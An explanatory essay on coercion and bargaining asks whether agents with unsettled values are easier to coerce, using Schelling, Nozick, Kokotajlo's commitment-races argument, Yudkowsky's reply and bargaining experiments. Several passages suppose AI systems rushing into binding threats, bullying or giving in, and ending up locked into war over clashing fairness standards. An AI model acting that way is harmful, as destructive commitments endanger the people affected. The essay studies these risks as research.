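# Whether an agent with unsettled values is easier or harder to coerce

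## What is coercion, and which parts of an agent's values can be unsettled?

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. Coercion matters in law and ethics because it invalidates consent and usually reduces the blame on people who do wrong under it. In the textbook cases, the target knows what he wants, such as to keep his life rather than his wallet. But a person, a government or a committee may face a threat before deciding what matters to it, or how much. Whether being undecided makes the target easier or harder to coerce is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "undecided" and "easier to coerce" mean.

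### How a threat works

A threat is a declared intention to make someone worse off unless they comply with a demand. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* takes as its plain case a gunman who will shoot a passer-by unless he gets the man's wallet, and calls the whole proposal a "demand/threat", since neither half does anything alone. Robert Nozick's account of 1969, which most later writers either accept or argue with, adds a condition about purpose. As E-IR's *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* sets it out, the threat must make the forbidden act a substantially worse choice for the target, and the threatener must be making it in order to get that result. ("Worse" than what is a harder question, and it decides whether a proposal is a threat or an offer.)

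Some threats only report what the speaker would do anyway, as when a shop says it will match a rival's price cut. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) singles out a more troublesome kind, which the threatener has no incentive to carry out either before the event or after. A gunman who shoots a passer-by for refusing his demand, for example, gains little and faces a murder charge. Extortion means getting something from a target by a threat of this kind.

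The threatener therefore has a problem of credibility, the degree to which the target expects the penalty to follow a refusal. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a threat burdens the threatener only when it fails, because only then does he have to carry it out. The target can work this out too, and a threat the target doesn't believe won't change its behavior.

The usual remedy is commitment, which means taking a step that the other side can see and that removes or penalises one's own option to back down. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. This is his reservation price, the most he would give up to get an agreement. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it, and the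 seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Threateners can similarly stake their reputation on following through, or delegate the threat to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, lists four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational.

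The target chooses after the threatener has made a commitment. In Ellsberg's model, the target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. A full commitment removes the threatener's option to accept resistance. Schelling uses a phrase from accident law, saying that commitment leaves the other party with the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage.

A threat meant to deter can stand indefinitely, and the target complies by doing nothing, but a threat meant to compel needs a deadline, as Slantchev stresses, or the target can delay its answer forever. Demands for money are meant to compel, so they put the most pressure on a target that wants more time to think.

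### When a threat pays

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on extortion, uses a simple example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it.

Bob has to lose more from the penalty than from complying, and by enough to make up for any doubt that the penalty will come. Write *D* for what the demand costs him, *L* for what the penalty would cost him, and *q* for his credence (his degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that Alice will press the button if he refuses. If paying really ends the matter, he does better to pay when

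*q* × *L* > *D*.

With *L* at $10,000 and *D* at $1,000, a credence above 0.1 is enough. Greater severity can make up for lower credibility, and vice versa, up to a point. Schelling remarks that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

Alice needs her expected gain to exceed her expected cost. Write *G* for what she gains if Bob pays, *K* for what carrying out the threat costs her, *c* for the cost of making it at all, and *p* for the chance that he pays. If she has committed herself fully, the threat is worth making when

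*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *K* + *c*.

If *G* is $1,000, *K* is $500 and threatening costs Alice nothing, Bob has to be more than one-third likely to pay. If preparing and delivering the threat costs her $100, he has to be more than 40% likely to pay.

The essay summarises this in three ratios and suggests that extortion works well only when all three favour the threatener. Her gain over her possible loss, *G*/*K*, should be above 1, and here it is 2. The target's loss from giving in over the further loss from refusing, *D*/(*L* − *D*), should be below 1, and here it is about 0.11. The harm to the target over the threatener's loss, *L*/*K*, should be above 1, and here it is 20. The first two cut-offs have some basis. When *G*/*K* is 1 and making the threat loses her nothing in itself, Alice breaks even if Bob gives in half the time. When *D*/(*L* − *D*) is 1, Bob is indifferent between giving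 in and refusing if he thinks the threat has a 50% chance of being real.

The requirement that the penalty hurt the target more than the threatener is doubtful. Schelling rejected it, using the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one, and Slantchev sets out to refute it as a common error. In the essay's own example, Alice's button would wipe out her money along with Bob's. But she would be risking $10,000 to gain $1,000, which is enough to explain why her threat looks weak. When the demand is for money that both sides value equally, comparing the harms to each side adds nothing, because any threat that meets the other two tests already hurts the target more than twice as much as it hurts the threatener.

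*Factors of extortion scenarios*, a companion essay, adds two complications. Giving in may cost the target more than the sum demanded, since it can encourage others to make similar threats, and this raises *D*. The target may also be able to retaliate. If Bob is certain to respond by pressing a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, her cost of following through rises from $500 to $2,500, and her threat is worth making only if he is more than 71% likely to pay.

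*L* depends more directly on what the target values than any of the other quantities do. A button that destroys money is a threat to Bob because he cares about money. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* notes that a target who hides or misrepresents its values makes it harder for a threatener to find the penalty that would hurt most. Unsettled values may create the same difficulty even when the target hides nothing, and the target may also be unable to say what its own *L* is.

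### Three ways for values to be unsettled

An agent has unsettled values when it has not finished deciding what matters or how much. That covers three conditions, and agents respond to pressure differently in each.

An agent is morally uncertain when it divides its credence among several moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a woman with £20 who could eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know every relevant fact about the nets and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them, because she is unsure which moral theory is right.

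For an agent in that state, MacAskill and colleagues prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness. The agent weights how good an option is on each theory by its credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. They argue against simply following the theory the agent finds most credible. Suppose an agent gives 51% credence to a theory on which some act is permissible and the alternative slightly wrong, and 49% to a theory on which the act is gravely wrong and the alternative permissible. Following the more credible theory would mean taking a 49% risk of doing something gravely wrong to avoid a slight wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness makes sense only if the theories measure what is at stake on a common scale, and MacAskill and colleagues concede that some do not.

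An agent may have no doubt about which things matter, yet have no fixed weights for them. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams imagines someone deciding whether to give a box of goods to an arts charity or a housing charity. If each option scores *x* for what it does for the arts and *y* for what it does against homelessness, its overall value is *Ax* + (1 − *A*)*y*, where *A* sets the rate of exchange between the two. According to Williams, there is no fact about exactly where *A* lies, although extreme settings are definitely wrong.

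One sign of this condition is that a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice. Say *A* may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and each charity would score 10 on its own value and nothing on the other. If the arts option's score rises to 11, it wins for values of *A* above about 0.48 and loses below that, so the choice remains unsettled. If the two options were exactly tied, any improvement to one would break the tie. An ordinary buyer has one reservation price, but a bargainer in this condition has a range of prices at which neither paying nor refusing is clearly a mistake. More study of the arts or of homelessness need not narrow that range, whereas the woman with £20 could in principle find out which theory is right.

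An agent's values can be unsettled because they have not yet formed. A newly founded body, or a young person, may have no attitude at all to something it will later care about a great deal. It has no set of theories about the matter to divide its credence among, and no pair of existing values that only need weighing against each other. What it comes to value will depend partly on what it experiences and chooses. Williams, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, describes a milder case in which someone who resolves a hard conflict one way must resolve similar conflicts the same way later to be consistent. A choice can therefore settle a weighting that nothing had settled before, and a choice made under threat might do so too.

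None of these is the same as an unsettled bargaining policy. A bargaining policy is a rule for answering demands and threats, and an agent can fix one while its values remain open. Schelling's negotiators, who may not go beyond what the legislature has authorised, can hold firm whatever they privately think of the issue. An agent can also have settled values but fail to keep to its policy. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports that the major Western powers all signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, and that only the United States and Britain have kept to it. The governments that paid presumably never doubted that they wanted their citizens back, but they abandoned their rule about paying. Policy and values aren't fully separate, since an agent choosing a rule of never paying has to ask how bad it would be if someone carried out a threat, which is a question about its values. But it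 can adopt the rule with only a rough answer.

### What counts as being easy to coerce

"Easy to coerce" is just as ambiguous. It could refer to how often others threaten the agent, how much the agent concedes, or how much harm threateners go on to do. One of these can rise while another falls. If Bob always pays, he loses $1,000 per threat, and nobody destroys anything. If he always refuses, but Alice didn't know this and has already committed to carrying out her threat, he concedes nothing and loses $10,000. If Alice can foresee that he will refuse, she doesn't threaten him.

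Judged only by concessions, the second Bob is hard to coerce, even though he ends up worst off. If Alice always follows through, Bob loses ten times as much by refusing a threat as by paying, so refusing leaves him better off overall only if it cuts the number of threats to less than a tenth. Arguments about undecided agents often start from one of these measures and end with a conclusion about another.

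### The council and the forest

In this report's running example, an arsonist threatens to burn down a council's forest unless the council pays him. This is extortion because he gains nothing from the fire itself. The council's members have not agreed on what the forest is worth, and the council as a whole divides its confidence among three moral theories.

| Theory | Council's credence | Most it would be worth paying to save the forest |
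|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 |
| B | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 |

Under theory A, the forest might matter only for the pleasure it gives people who walk there. Under theory B, an old forest might have great value in itself, and under theory C it might have no moral value. Giving the figures in the same units assumes, generously, that the theories share a common scale. This is an example of moral uncertainty, but small changes make it cover the other conditions. The council could be sure that both trees and public money matter but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, or it could be newly elected and never have thought about the forest. In each version, the council could pass a by-law against paying arsonists while continuing to debate the value of the trees.

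People disagree about what the arsonist can get out of such a council. One view is that the council is in a weak bargaining position, because whoever commits first sets the terms, and a council that cannot yet say what it wants will find it hard to commit. The opposing view is that indecision protects the council, because a target's ignorance or unavailability can deter a threatener, as Schelling observed, and because it is hard to threaten a value that nobody yet holds.

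## Why are undecided agents thought to bargain from weakness?

The argument that undecided agents are weak starts from a problem in ordinary bargaining. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer would pay up to $20,000. Suppose the seller would take as little as $16,000. Both men prefer any price in between to no sale, so at any such price, at least one would concede more rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. Even if they knew everything about each other's finances, they would have no reason to settle on one figure. The haggling stops when one of them can no longer concede, which seems to put anyone still free to change his mind at a disadvantage.

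### Why the first firm offer wins

To isolate this effect, Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept that price or keep the house, and he accepts. If the seller speaks first and says "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer pays $19,000. The buyer gains $4,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second, so speaking first is worth $3,000 to the buyer.

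Schelling then supposes that only some people belong to the cult that holds these words binding, and that everyone knows who they are. Members can make final offers, but when anyone else names a price, the other side treats it as an opening bid. An undecided agent seems to resemble a non-member, since it can announce a limit but can't honestly say that it won't reconsider.

Committing first also helps an agent resist threats. If a council has visibly bound itself never to pay arsonists, an arsonist gains nothing by threatening its forest and then burning it. But while the council is still debating, he can bind himself to burning the forest unless it pays, and the council then has to choose between paying and losing the trees.

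Going first is also risky. If the buyer and seller bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling notes that fear of such a stalemate can discourage people from committing.

The advantage also depends on the other side seeing the commitment clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in how the second mover observes the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. If the second mover already expects a particular move and knows that his view of it is a little unreliable, he will attribute any surprise to error and respond to the move he expected, so the first mover gains nothing by making a different one. This reasoning applies only if the second mover is sure what to expect. An arsonist with no idea what an undecided council will do would probably learn something from even a garbled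 report of a by-law.

### What principles add to a commitment

Real bargainers can't bind themselves just by saying so, so they have to give the other side some reason to think they won't move. Schelling argues that a number alone rarely does this. It is hard to believe that a union would hold out for exactly $2.07½ an hour and refuse $2.02¼, because neither figure is a natural place to stop. The union can more plausibly commit itself to a principle, such as profit-sharing or matching the cost of living, that happens to yield $2.07½.

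A bargainer who invokes a principle also has more to lose by conceding. Schelling's example is a government that has consistently refused to recognise regimes imposed by force and bases its present demand on that record. If the government gave way, it would discredit the principle as well as lose the point at issue, so the other side can believe that it would prefer stalemate.

Strong feeling among the people a negotiator represents can have the same effect. Schelling describes union officials who want $2, expect management to offer $1.60, and persuade their members beforehand that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less than $2. The officials then can't accept $1.60 without losing their positions, and management can see that. Officials whose members disagree about what they want from the talks would find this harder to do.

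The undecided council has few such resources. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness, the most it would pay to save the forest is 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0, or 106. But that limit comes almost entirely from the 10% credence it gives to theory B. If a good speech moved half of that credence to theory C, the limit would fall to 56. The council can't stake a record of protecting ancient woodland if it has none, and the arsonist has no reason to think that 106, or any lower limit, will still hold after the next meeting.

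Open questions also give the other side something to argue about. Schelling points out that one can sometimes talk an opponent out of a commitment by showing that its terms are ambiguous, and that visible loopholes make a threat less credible. Loopholes should weaken a refusal in the same way. If the council says it won't pay unless further study shows that the forest is very valuable, the arsonist can argue that it is.

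### Why agents might race to commit

If committing first is such an advantage, an agent that foresees threats has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking. The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With the row player's payoff first, the game might look like this:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
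| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel can only go straight, so the other driver does best by swerving. She gets 1 and he gets −1. But suppose each has to decide about the wheel without seeing what the other has done. Let *r* be the chance, in her view, that he has thrown his out. If she throws out hers, she expects (1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × (−10), or 1 − 11*r*. If she keeps hers, she will swerve when he is committed, and we can assume they both swerve when he isn't, so she expects −*r*. Throwing out the wheel is better whenever *r* is below 0.1.

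If each driver puts the chance that the other will throw out the steering wheel at 5%, each expects 0.45 from throwing out their own and −0.05 from keeping it. So both throw out their wheels and get −10. With more thought, each might have realised that the other was reasoning in the same way and that 5% was far too low. But if one driver pauses to think, the other may throw out the wheel first.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo generalises this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about, are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control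 what the other does.

For Kokotajlo, an agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own choice, regardless of which acted earlier. The other agent will then adapt to that commitment. It can also learn of the commitment without observing it, by working out what its opponent is likely to have done. Thinking harder about an opponent can therefore have the same effect as watching it commit, so an agent that understands this has a reason to stop thinking and make its own commitment.

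The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first. Kokotajlo compares the problem to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or let it grow. Both gain if they let it grow for a long time, but each would like to take the larger share just before the other does.

One danger is that agents commit to incompatible ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The two solutions often agree, but suppose the systems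 are dividing 100 units of land and one of them can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the system that can use only 50 and 67 to the other. If each has adopted the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about 117, and each thinks the other is the bully. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems end up locked into war.

How serious this problem is depends on how easily agents can bind themselves. Schelling observed that people and nations have no simple, universal way to do so, and that most available methods are ambiguous or unreliable. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately couldn't commit herself to it. He expects AI systems to bind themselves much more easily, because they could alter their own code. For a council, which can repeal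 its by-laws, the race to commit should be slower and a mistake less harmful. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is a big one, and he thinks that among people, concern for reputation usually outweighs the temptation to give in.

### Making excessive demands unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and decision theorist, replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose Yudkowsky and another player can share $10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player insists on $6. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player can expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better to ask for a fair share. Yudkowsky would accept a demand for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, which again yields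 just under $5. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because Yudkowsky responds the same way whenever the demand was made.

This policy loses money when it fails to deter an unfair demand. If the other player demands $6 regardless, Yudkowsky gets about $3.33 on average, less than the $4 he would get by always agreeing. But he still does much better than someone who refuses every unfair split and gets nothing.

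The policy also makes failed deals less common when the two sides disagree about what is fair. If the other player sincerely believes she deserves $6, and defends that figure the same way, she will accept an even split slightly less than 4/5 of the time. They then fail to agree about a sixth of the time if she demands $6, and about a fifth of the time if he proposes an even split. Two players rigidly committed to $5 and $6 would fail every time.

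The method also applies to extortion. Alice threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000, and the threat is worth making only if he is more than one-third likely to pay. He can therefore make it unprofitable by paying with a probability just below one-third. In general, if making the threat costs her nothing, he needs to keep the probability below *K*/(*G* + *K*), where *G* is her gain if he pays and *K* is her cost of carrying out the threat. Bob has to estimate both quantities, but neither depends on what he values. If Alice has committed herself anyway, he can expect to lose about $7,000, because he will probably refuse and lose the $10,000. Never paying would deter her just as well, but he would be certain to lose the $10,000 if it failed.

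Kokotajlo accepted most of this. An agent that sometimes takes nothing rather than $4 is not a consequentialist in his sense, and he agreed that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle such cases well. But he worried about the AI systems people will actually build. On standard accounts of rationality, an agent should respond as best it can to whatever its opponent has done, and a system might pick up that habit from its designers or its surroundings before it was sophisticated enough to replace it. He added that bullying becomes a poor strategy when many potential victims have defences like Yudkowsky's, since it leads mostly to damaging fights.

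A stronger objection is that the other player can adopt a similar policy, committing herself to punish anyone whose idea of a fair share is too far from her own, to push him towards hers. Yudkowsky's policy is good at shaping the behavior of someone who will adapt to it, but it does less well against someone who has decided never to adapt because she expects her opponent to. Both players can reason this way, and game theory alone doesn't determine which of them should give way.

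### Committing to a procedure

Others in the debate proposed committing to a method without fixing the result. An agent might promise that it and any bargaining partner will first use a specified procedure to agree on the facts, then apply an agreed standard of fairness to them. It could add that it will follow this method unless the other side's reasons persuade it to use another. The agent could then keep learning about the world after committing. The two sides could still dispute which standard to use, as the example of the land shows.

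Kokotajlo thought this reasonable but was wary of it, because several commitments that had once seemed good to him later turned out to be dangerous. In his original essay, he says that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to practise it. An updateless agent follows whatever policy looked best before it learned the details of its situation, which amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo was later glad he had been unable to bind himself.

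A deeper problem for conditional commitments is that bargaining power trades off against the ability to respond to what one learns. A driver in Chicken who always looks first, and goes straight only if the other driver is going to swerve, never crashes. But anyone who knows her policy can throw out his steering wheel, knowing she will swerve, so she gets −1 whenever someone does this. A driver who always goes straight gets 1 against drivers like her and −10 against drivers like himself. Which policy is better depends on how common the two types are, which each driver has to guess.

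An opponent who commits first can still influence an agent that learns everything before deciding which facts to act on. The agent can prevent this by making that decision independent of what it has learned, but then it gives up the benefit of learning. Yudkowsky objects that a well-designed agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. This removes any reason to stay ignorant, but it doesn't specify which responses the earlier self should choose, and agents that start with different beliefs may choose responses that clash.

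The problem remains open. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published an agenda in April 2026 that includes a case much like the two drivers. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late. The group's preferred remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, they might keep their original demands but agree that if talks fail, they will honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, which would avoid the destruction.

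This approach should appeal to an undecided agent because it doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that an agent may fear others will demand more once conflict is less damaging, and that the parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt. An earlier, hasty commitment could also rule the approach out.

### From an unsettled policy to unsettled values

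These arguments all concern the disadvantage of lacking a bargaining policy, and none of them assumes that anyone's values are unsettled. The drivers in Chicken know exactly how much they would hate to crash. The house buyer knows that the house is worth $20,000 to him, and he still loses $3,000 if the seller speaks first. Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards can have definite goals. If agents with settled values are exposed to the commitment race, settling one's values is not enough to escape it, and a further premise is needed to show that unsettled values weaken an agent's position.

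An agent can sometimes adopt a policy before it knows what it values, so the claim that it never can is too strong to explain why undecided agents are thought to bargain from weakness. If the buyer is sure the house is worth more than $16,000 to him, he can commit to paying no more than that without knowing whether it is worth $19,000 or $25,000. Bob can work out how often to pay Alice from her gains and losses alone. The council's by-law can rest on a principle about not rewarding criminals, which its members may share even if they disagree about trees.

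A convention can sometimes take the place of a commitment. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) analyses a game similar to Chicken in which two people each claim an asset or defer. A sole claimant gets 99, and if both claim it, they fight and lose 1 each. The game has three equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone). In two of them, one person claims and the other defers. In the third, each claims with a probability of 99%, so they nearly always fight, and on average neither gains anything. A shared idea of who is entitled to the asset can settle which equilibrium they play, even if both are entirely selfish. Undecided parties will therefore tend to lose if everyone expects them to give way. But if the convention is that owners keep what they own, an owner who has never considered what the asset is worth is as well protected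 as one who has. This protection works better against rivals than against criminals, because Myerson's model is about ownership and an arsonist, by definition, ignores the convention.

A more modest premise is that unsettled values make it harder to tell whether a policy is worth having. Suppose that arsonists demand 20 for each of several equally valuable forests and burn any forest the council refuses to pay for. Under theories A and C, a forest is worth less than 20, so the council should refuse even without the by-law and loses nothing by passing it. Under theory B, each forest is worth 1,000, and the by-law is better than always paying only if it cuts the number of threats to less than 2% of what it would otherwise be. At the council's weighted value of 106, the number has to fall to less than about 19%. The council's doubts therefore affect its choice of policy, but only because the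 stakes are very high under theory B. If it were divided only between theories A and C, it could pass the by-law before settling what the forests are worth.

Unsettled values may also make a policy less credible, though how much depends on how they are unsettled. A morally uncertain council might become convinced of theory B when the arsonist arrives, and repeal its by-law. It could guard against this by making repeal slow, as with Schelling's board of directors, which cannot meet again for several months. An agent whose values have not yet formed has a similar problem, and it also can't list the views that might tempt it to back down. But an agent that merely has no exact rate of exchange between trees and money may be able to refuse a wide range of demands without making a clear mistake, so it should find it relatively easy to stick to a policy of refusing them.

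The argument that unsettled values weaken an agent is most convincing when the agent's bargaining policy uses those values directly. Yudkowsky's method requires a view about what share is fair, so an agent without one can't use it to divide $10. If the agent picks a standard in a hurry, it risks the kind of clash that Kokotajlo describes. An undecided agent therefore has a reason to work out early which demands it considers fair and which it considers bullying.

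The council has less reason to hurry over everything else. In his later replies, Kokotajlo suggested that agents could put off thinking in detail about what their adversaries might commit to until they had found a good bargaining strategy. He argued that a committed opponent gains leverage over an agent through the agent's knowledge of that commitment. Studying the value of old forests doesn't give the council that knowledge, so the study can continue while the by-law is being drafted and after it has passed.

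## When do ignorance and unavailability protect a bargainer?

Kokotajlo's idea that an agent can protect itself by not studying its opponents' commitments has a precedent in Schelling. Several of the defences Schelling described for the target of a threat involve knowing less or being able to do less. An undecided agent has only some of these defences.

### Four ways to be out of reach

A threat achieves nothing if the target never hears it. Schelling points out that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom from a family he can't contact. He suggests a law requiring the immediate confinement of a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, though he admits it may be impractical. If kidnappers knew that nobody would be free to receive their demands, they would have much less reason to take anyone. Cutting off communication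 works even when the target is obviously doing it to avoid threats, because the threatener still can't deliver one.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, uses Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* to show how someone can lose this protection. Angelo, governing in the Duke's place, intends to execute a prisoner but has no reason to torture him. The prisoner's sister then comes to plead for his life. Angelo finds her attractive and proposes a dishonorable bargain. When she declines, he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. By coming, she showed Angelo what she cared about and gave him someone to threaten.

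Being unreachable can also help in ordinary bargaining. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines two parachutists who land in different parts of a mountain range and must meet to win a prize. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive, so he announces where he is and sits down. The other has to climb for two days to reach him, and later learns that the first man broke his receiver on purpose. Commenters pointed out that if both know the trick, they are playing Chicken. If both break their receivers, each waits on his own hill and nobody wins the prize.

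A target may hear a threat and still fail to understand or believe it. Schelling says that a target can deter threats by pretending to be too dull to understand them or too stubborn to heed them. He thinks "genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief" may work best, since it is more likely to convince the threatener. He later added that a rational person might have reason to destroy his own rationality if someone was about to make a threat that relied on it.

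The philosopher Derek Parfit turned that remark into a story, "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious about killing the others. The man therefore drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, even though the man might do something terrible before the drug wears off.

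A target can also be unable to give the threatener what he wants, such as proof of obedience. If voters could show how they had voted, a gang could threaten to beat anyone who voted against its candidate. Under a secret ballot, voters can't prove how they voted, so the gang can't make the beating depend on it, and the threat gives them no reason to obey. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If it were optional, the gang could force voters to give it up.

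The time lock on a bank vault works in much the same way, as do signs on trucks saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and locks. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from angry students. But a threatener can sometimes get round this defence. Schelling notes that a vote buyer can pay voters if his candidate wins, without knowing how any of them voted. Similarly, a gang could threaten to burn a village if the gang's candidate lost there.

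Schelling's remaining defence is a restricted agenda, since some extortionists need an existing negotiation to which they can attach a threat. Suppose two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a purely punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's delegates have no instructions about other goods, or if the rules forbid mentioning them until the talks are over, the threat has to wait for another opportunity. *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers* gives a related example of union leaders who avoid meeting their members during a strike to show management that only a better offer will end it. Leaders who haven't consulted their members presumably can't claim permission to settle for less.

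### The threatener has to know in time

Ignorance and unavailability work by removing the threatener's reason to commit himself, so he has to know about them before he does. Schelling says it does no good to be out of town when a messenger arrives with a threat if the sender is already committed to it. The threatener then has to carry it out, and both sides lose. For this reason, Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to make it plain that the crowd's threats aren't getting through to them, by moving constantly, catching nobody's eye and not reacting to jeers.

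Suppose, as before, that Alice demands $1,000 from Bob, and that it would cost her $500 to destroy his $10,000. Bob would pay if he received the demand, but he may be away on a month's walking holiday without a phone. Alice can commit herself by setting the button to trigger automatically on Friday unless the money arrives.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is at home and pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
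| Bob is away, and Alice learns this before committing | 0 | 0 |
| Bob is away, and Alice learns this only after committing | −$500 | −$10,000 |

If *k* is the chance that Alice finds out in time, Bob can expect to lose (1 − *k*) × $10,000 by going away. He would lose $1,000 at home, so going away reduces his expected loss only if *k* is above 0.9. For example, going away raises it to $2,000 if *k* is 0.8 and lowers it to $500 if *k* is 0.95.

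Alice may know roughly how many of her targets are away without being able to find out which ones. If a fraction *u* are away and the rest would pay, she expects to gain (1 − *u*) × $1,000 − *u* × $500 from each threat, which is positive whenever *u* is below two-thirds. So if half are away, she threatens all of them, and the absent half lose everything. If three-quarters are away, she threatens nobody, including the people at home who would have paid. A defence that threateners can't see therefore protects nobody until it is common enough to make threats unprofitable on average.

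Protection depends on when the threatener commits, which may be after he first makes the threat. Parfit's robber has already announced his threat when the father takes the drug, but has not committed to carrying it out. He would have shot one child to persuade the father that he would shoot the others, but the drug has made the father impossible to persuade. If the robber had brought a bomb that would explode unless the safe was opened, the drug would have guaranteed the explosion.

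### Evidence from bargaining experiments

Economists have tested whether ignorance can strengthen a bargainer, though in games about dividing money rather than extortion. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen to divide 100 points in pairs, over 15 rounds. Player A demanded a number of points, and then player B did the same. If their demands totaled 100 or less, each got what they had asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing.

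In one version, player B decided at the start whether he would see A's demand before making his own, and A learned of this decision before demanding anything. Looking puts B in a weak position, because if A has demanded 80, B can ask for 20 or get nothing. But if A knows that B won't look, demanding 80 is foolish, because B won't know that he needs to ask for less. An even split is then the obvious target for both. Fewer than 40% of B players chose not to look in the first round, but more than 85% did so by the end, apparently because they had to learn from experience that ignorance could help them.

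In another version, A knew that B had chosen whether to look but didn't know what he had decided. Whether A knew B's decision affected the averages.

| | A's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knows that B won't look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A knows that B will look | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| A doesn't know, and B doesn't look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| A doesn't know, and B looks | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

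When A knew whether B had looked, B players who avoided looking earned about 15 points more than those who looked. When A didn't know, B players who avoided looking earned about 12 points less, and A lost about 23. This is close to what Schelling's condition predicts, although the players who looked may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. B players chose not to look only 18% of the time when A couldn't tell whether they had.

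Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, studied proposers who didn't know how their offers would affect the other side. In their experiment, with 592 participants in Cologne, a proposer chose between an option that paid her €6 and one that paid her €4. A random draw determined which option gave the responder €5 and which gave him €1. The responder knew the result of the draw and could accept or reject the proposer's choice. If he rejected it, both got nothing.

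When the €6 option left the responder with only €1 and the proposer knew this, 11 of 16 responders (69%) were willing to accept it. When she didn't know, 15 of 16 (94%) were. This difference of four people is not significant by the usual standard. But across both results of the draw, ignorant proposers earned €5.69 on average and informed ones €5.19, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

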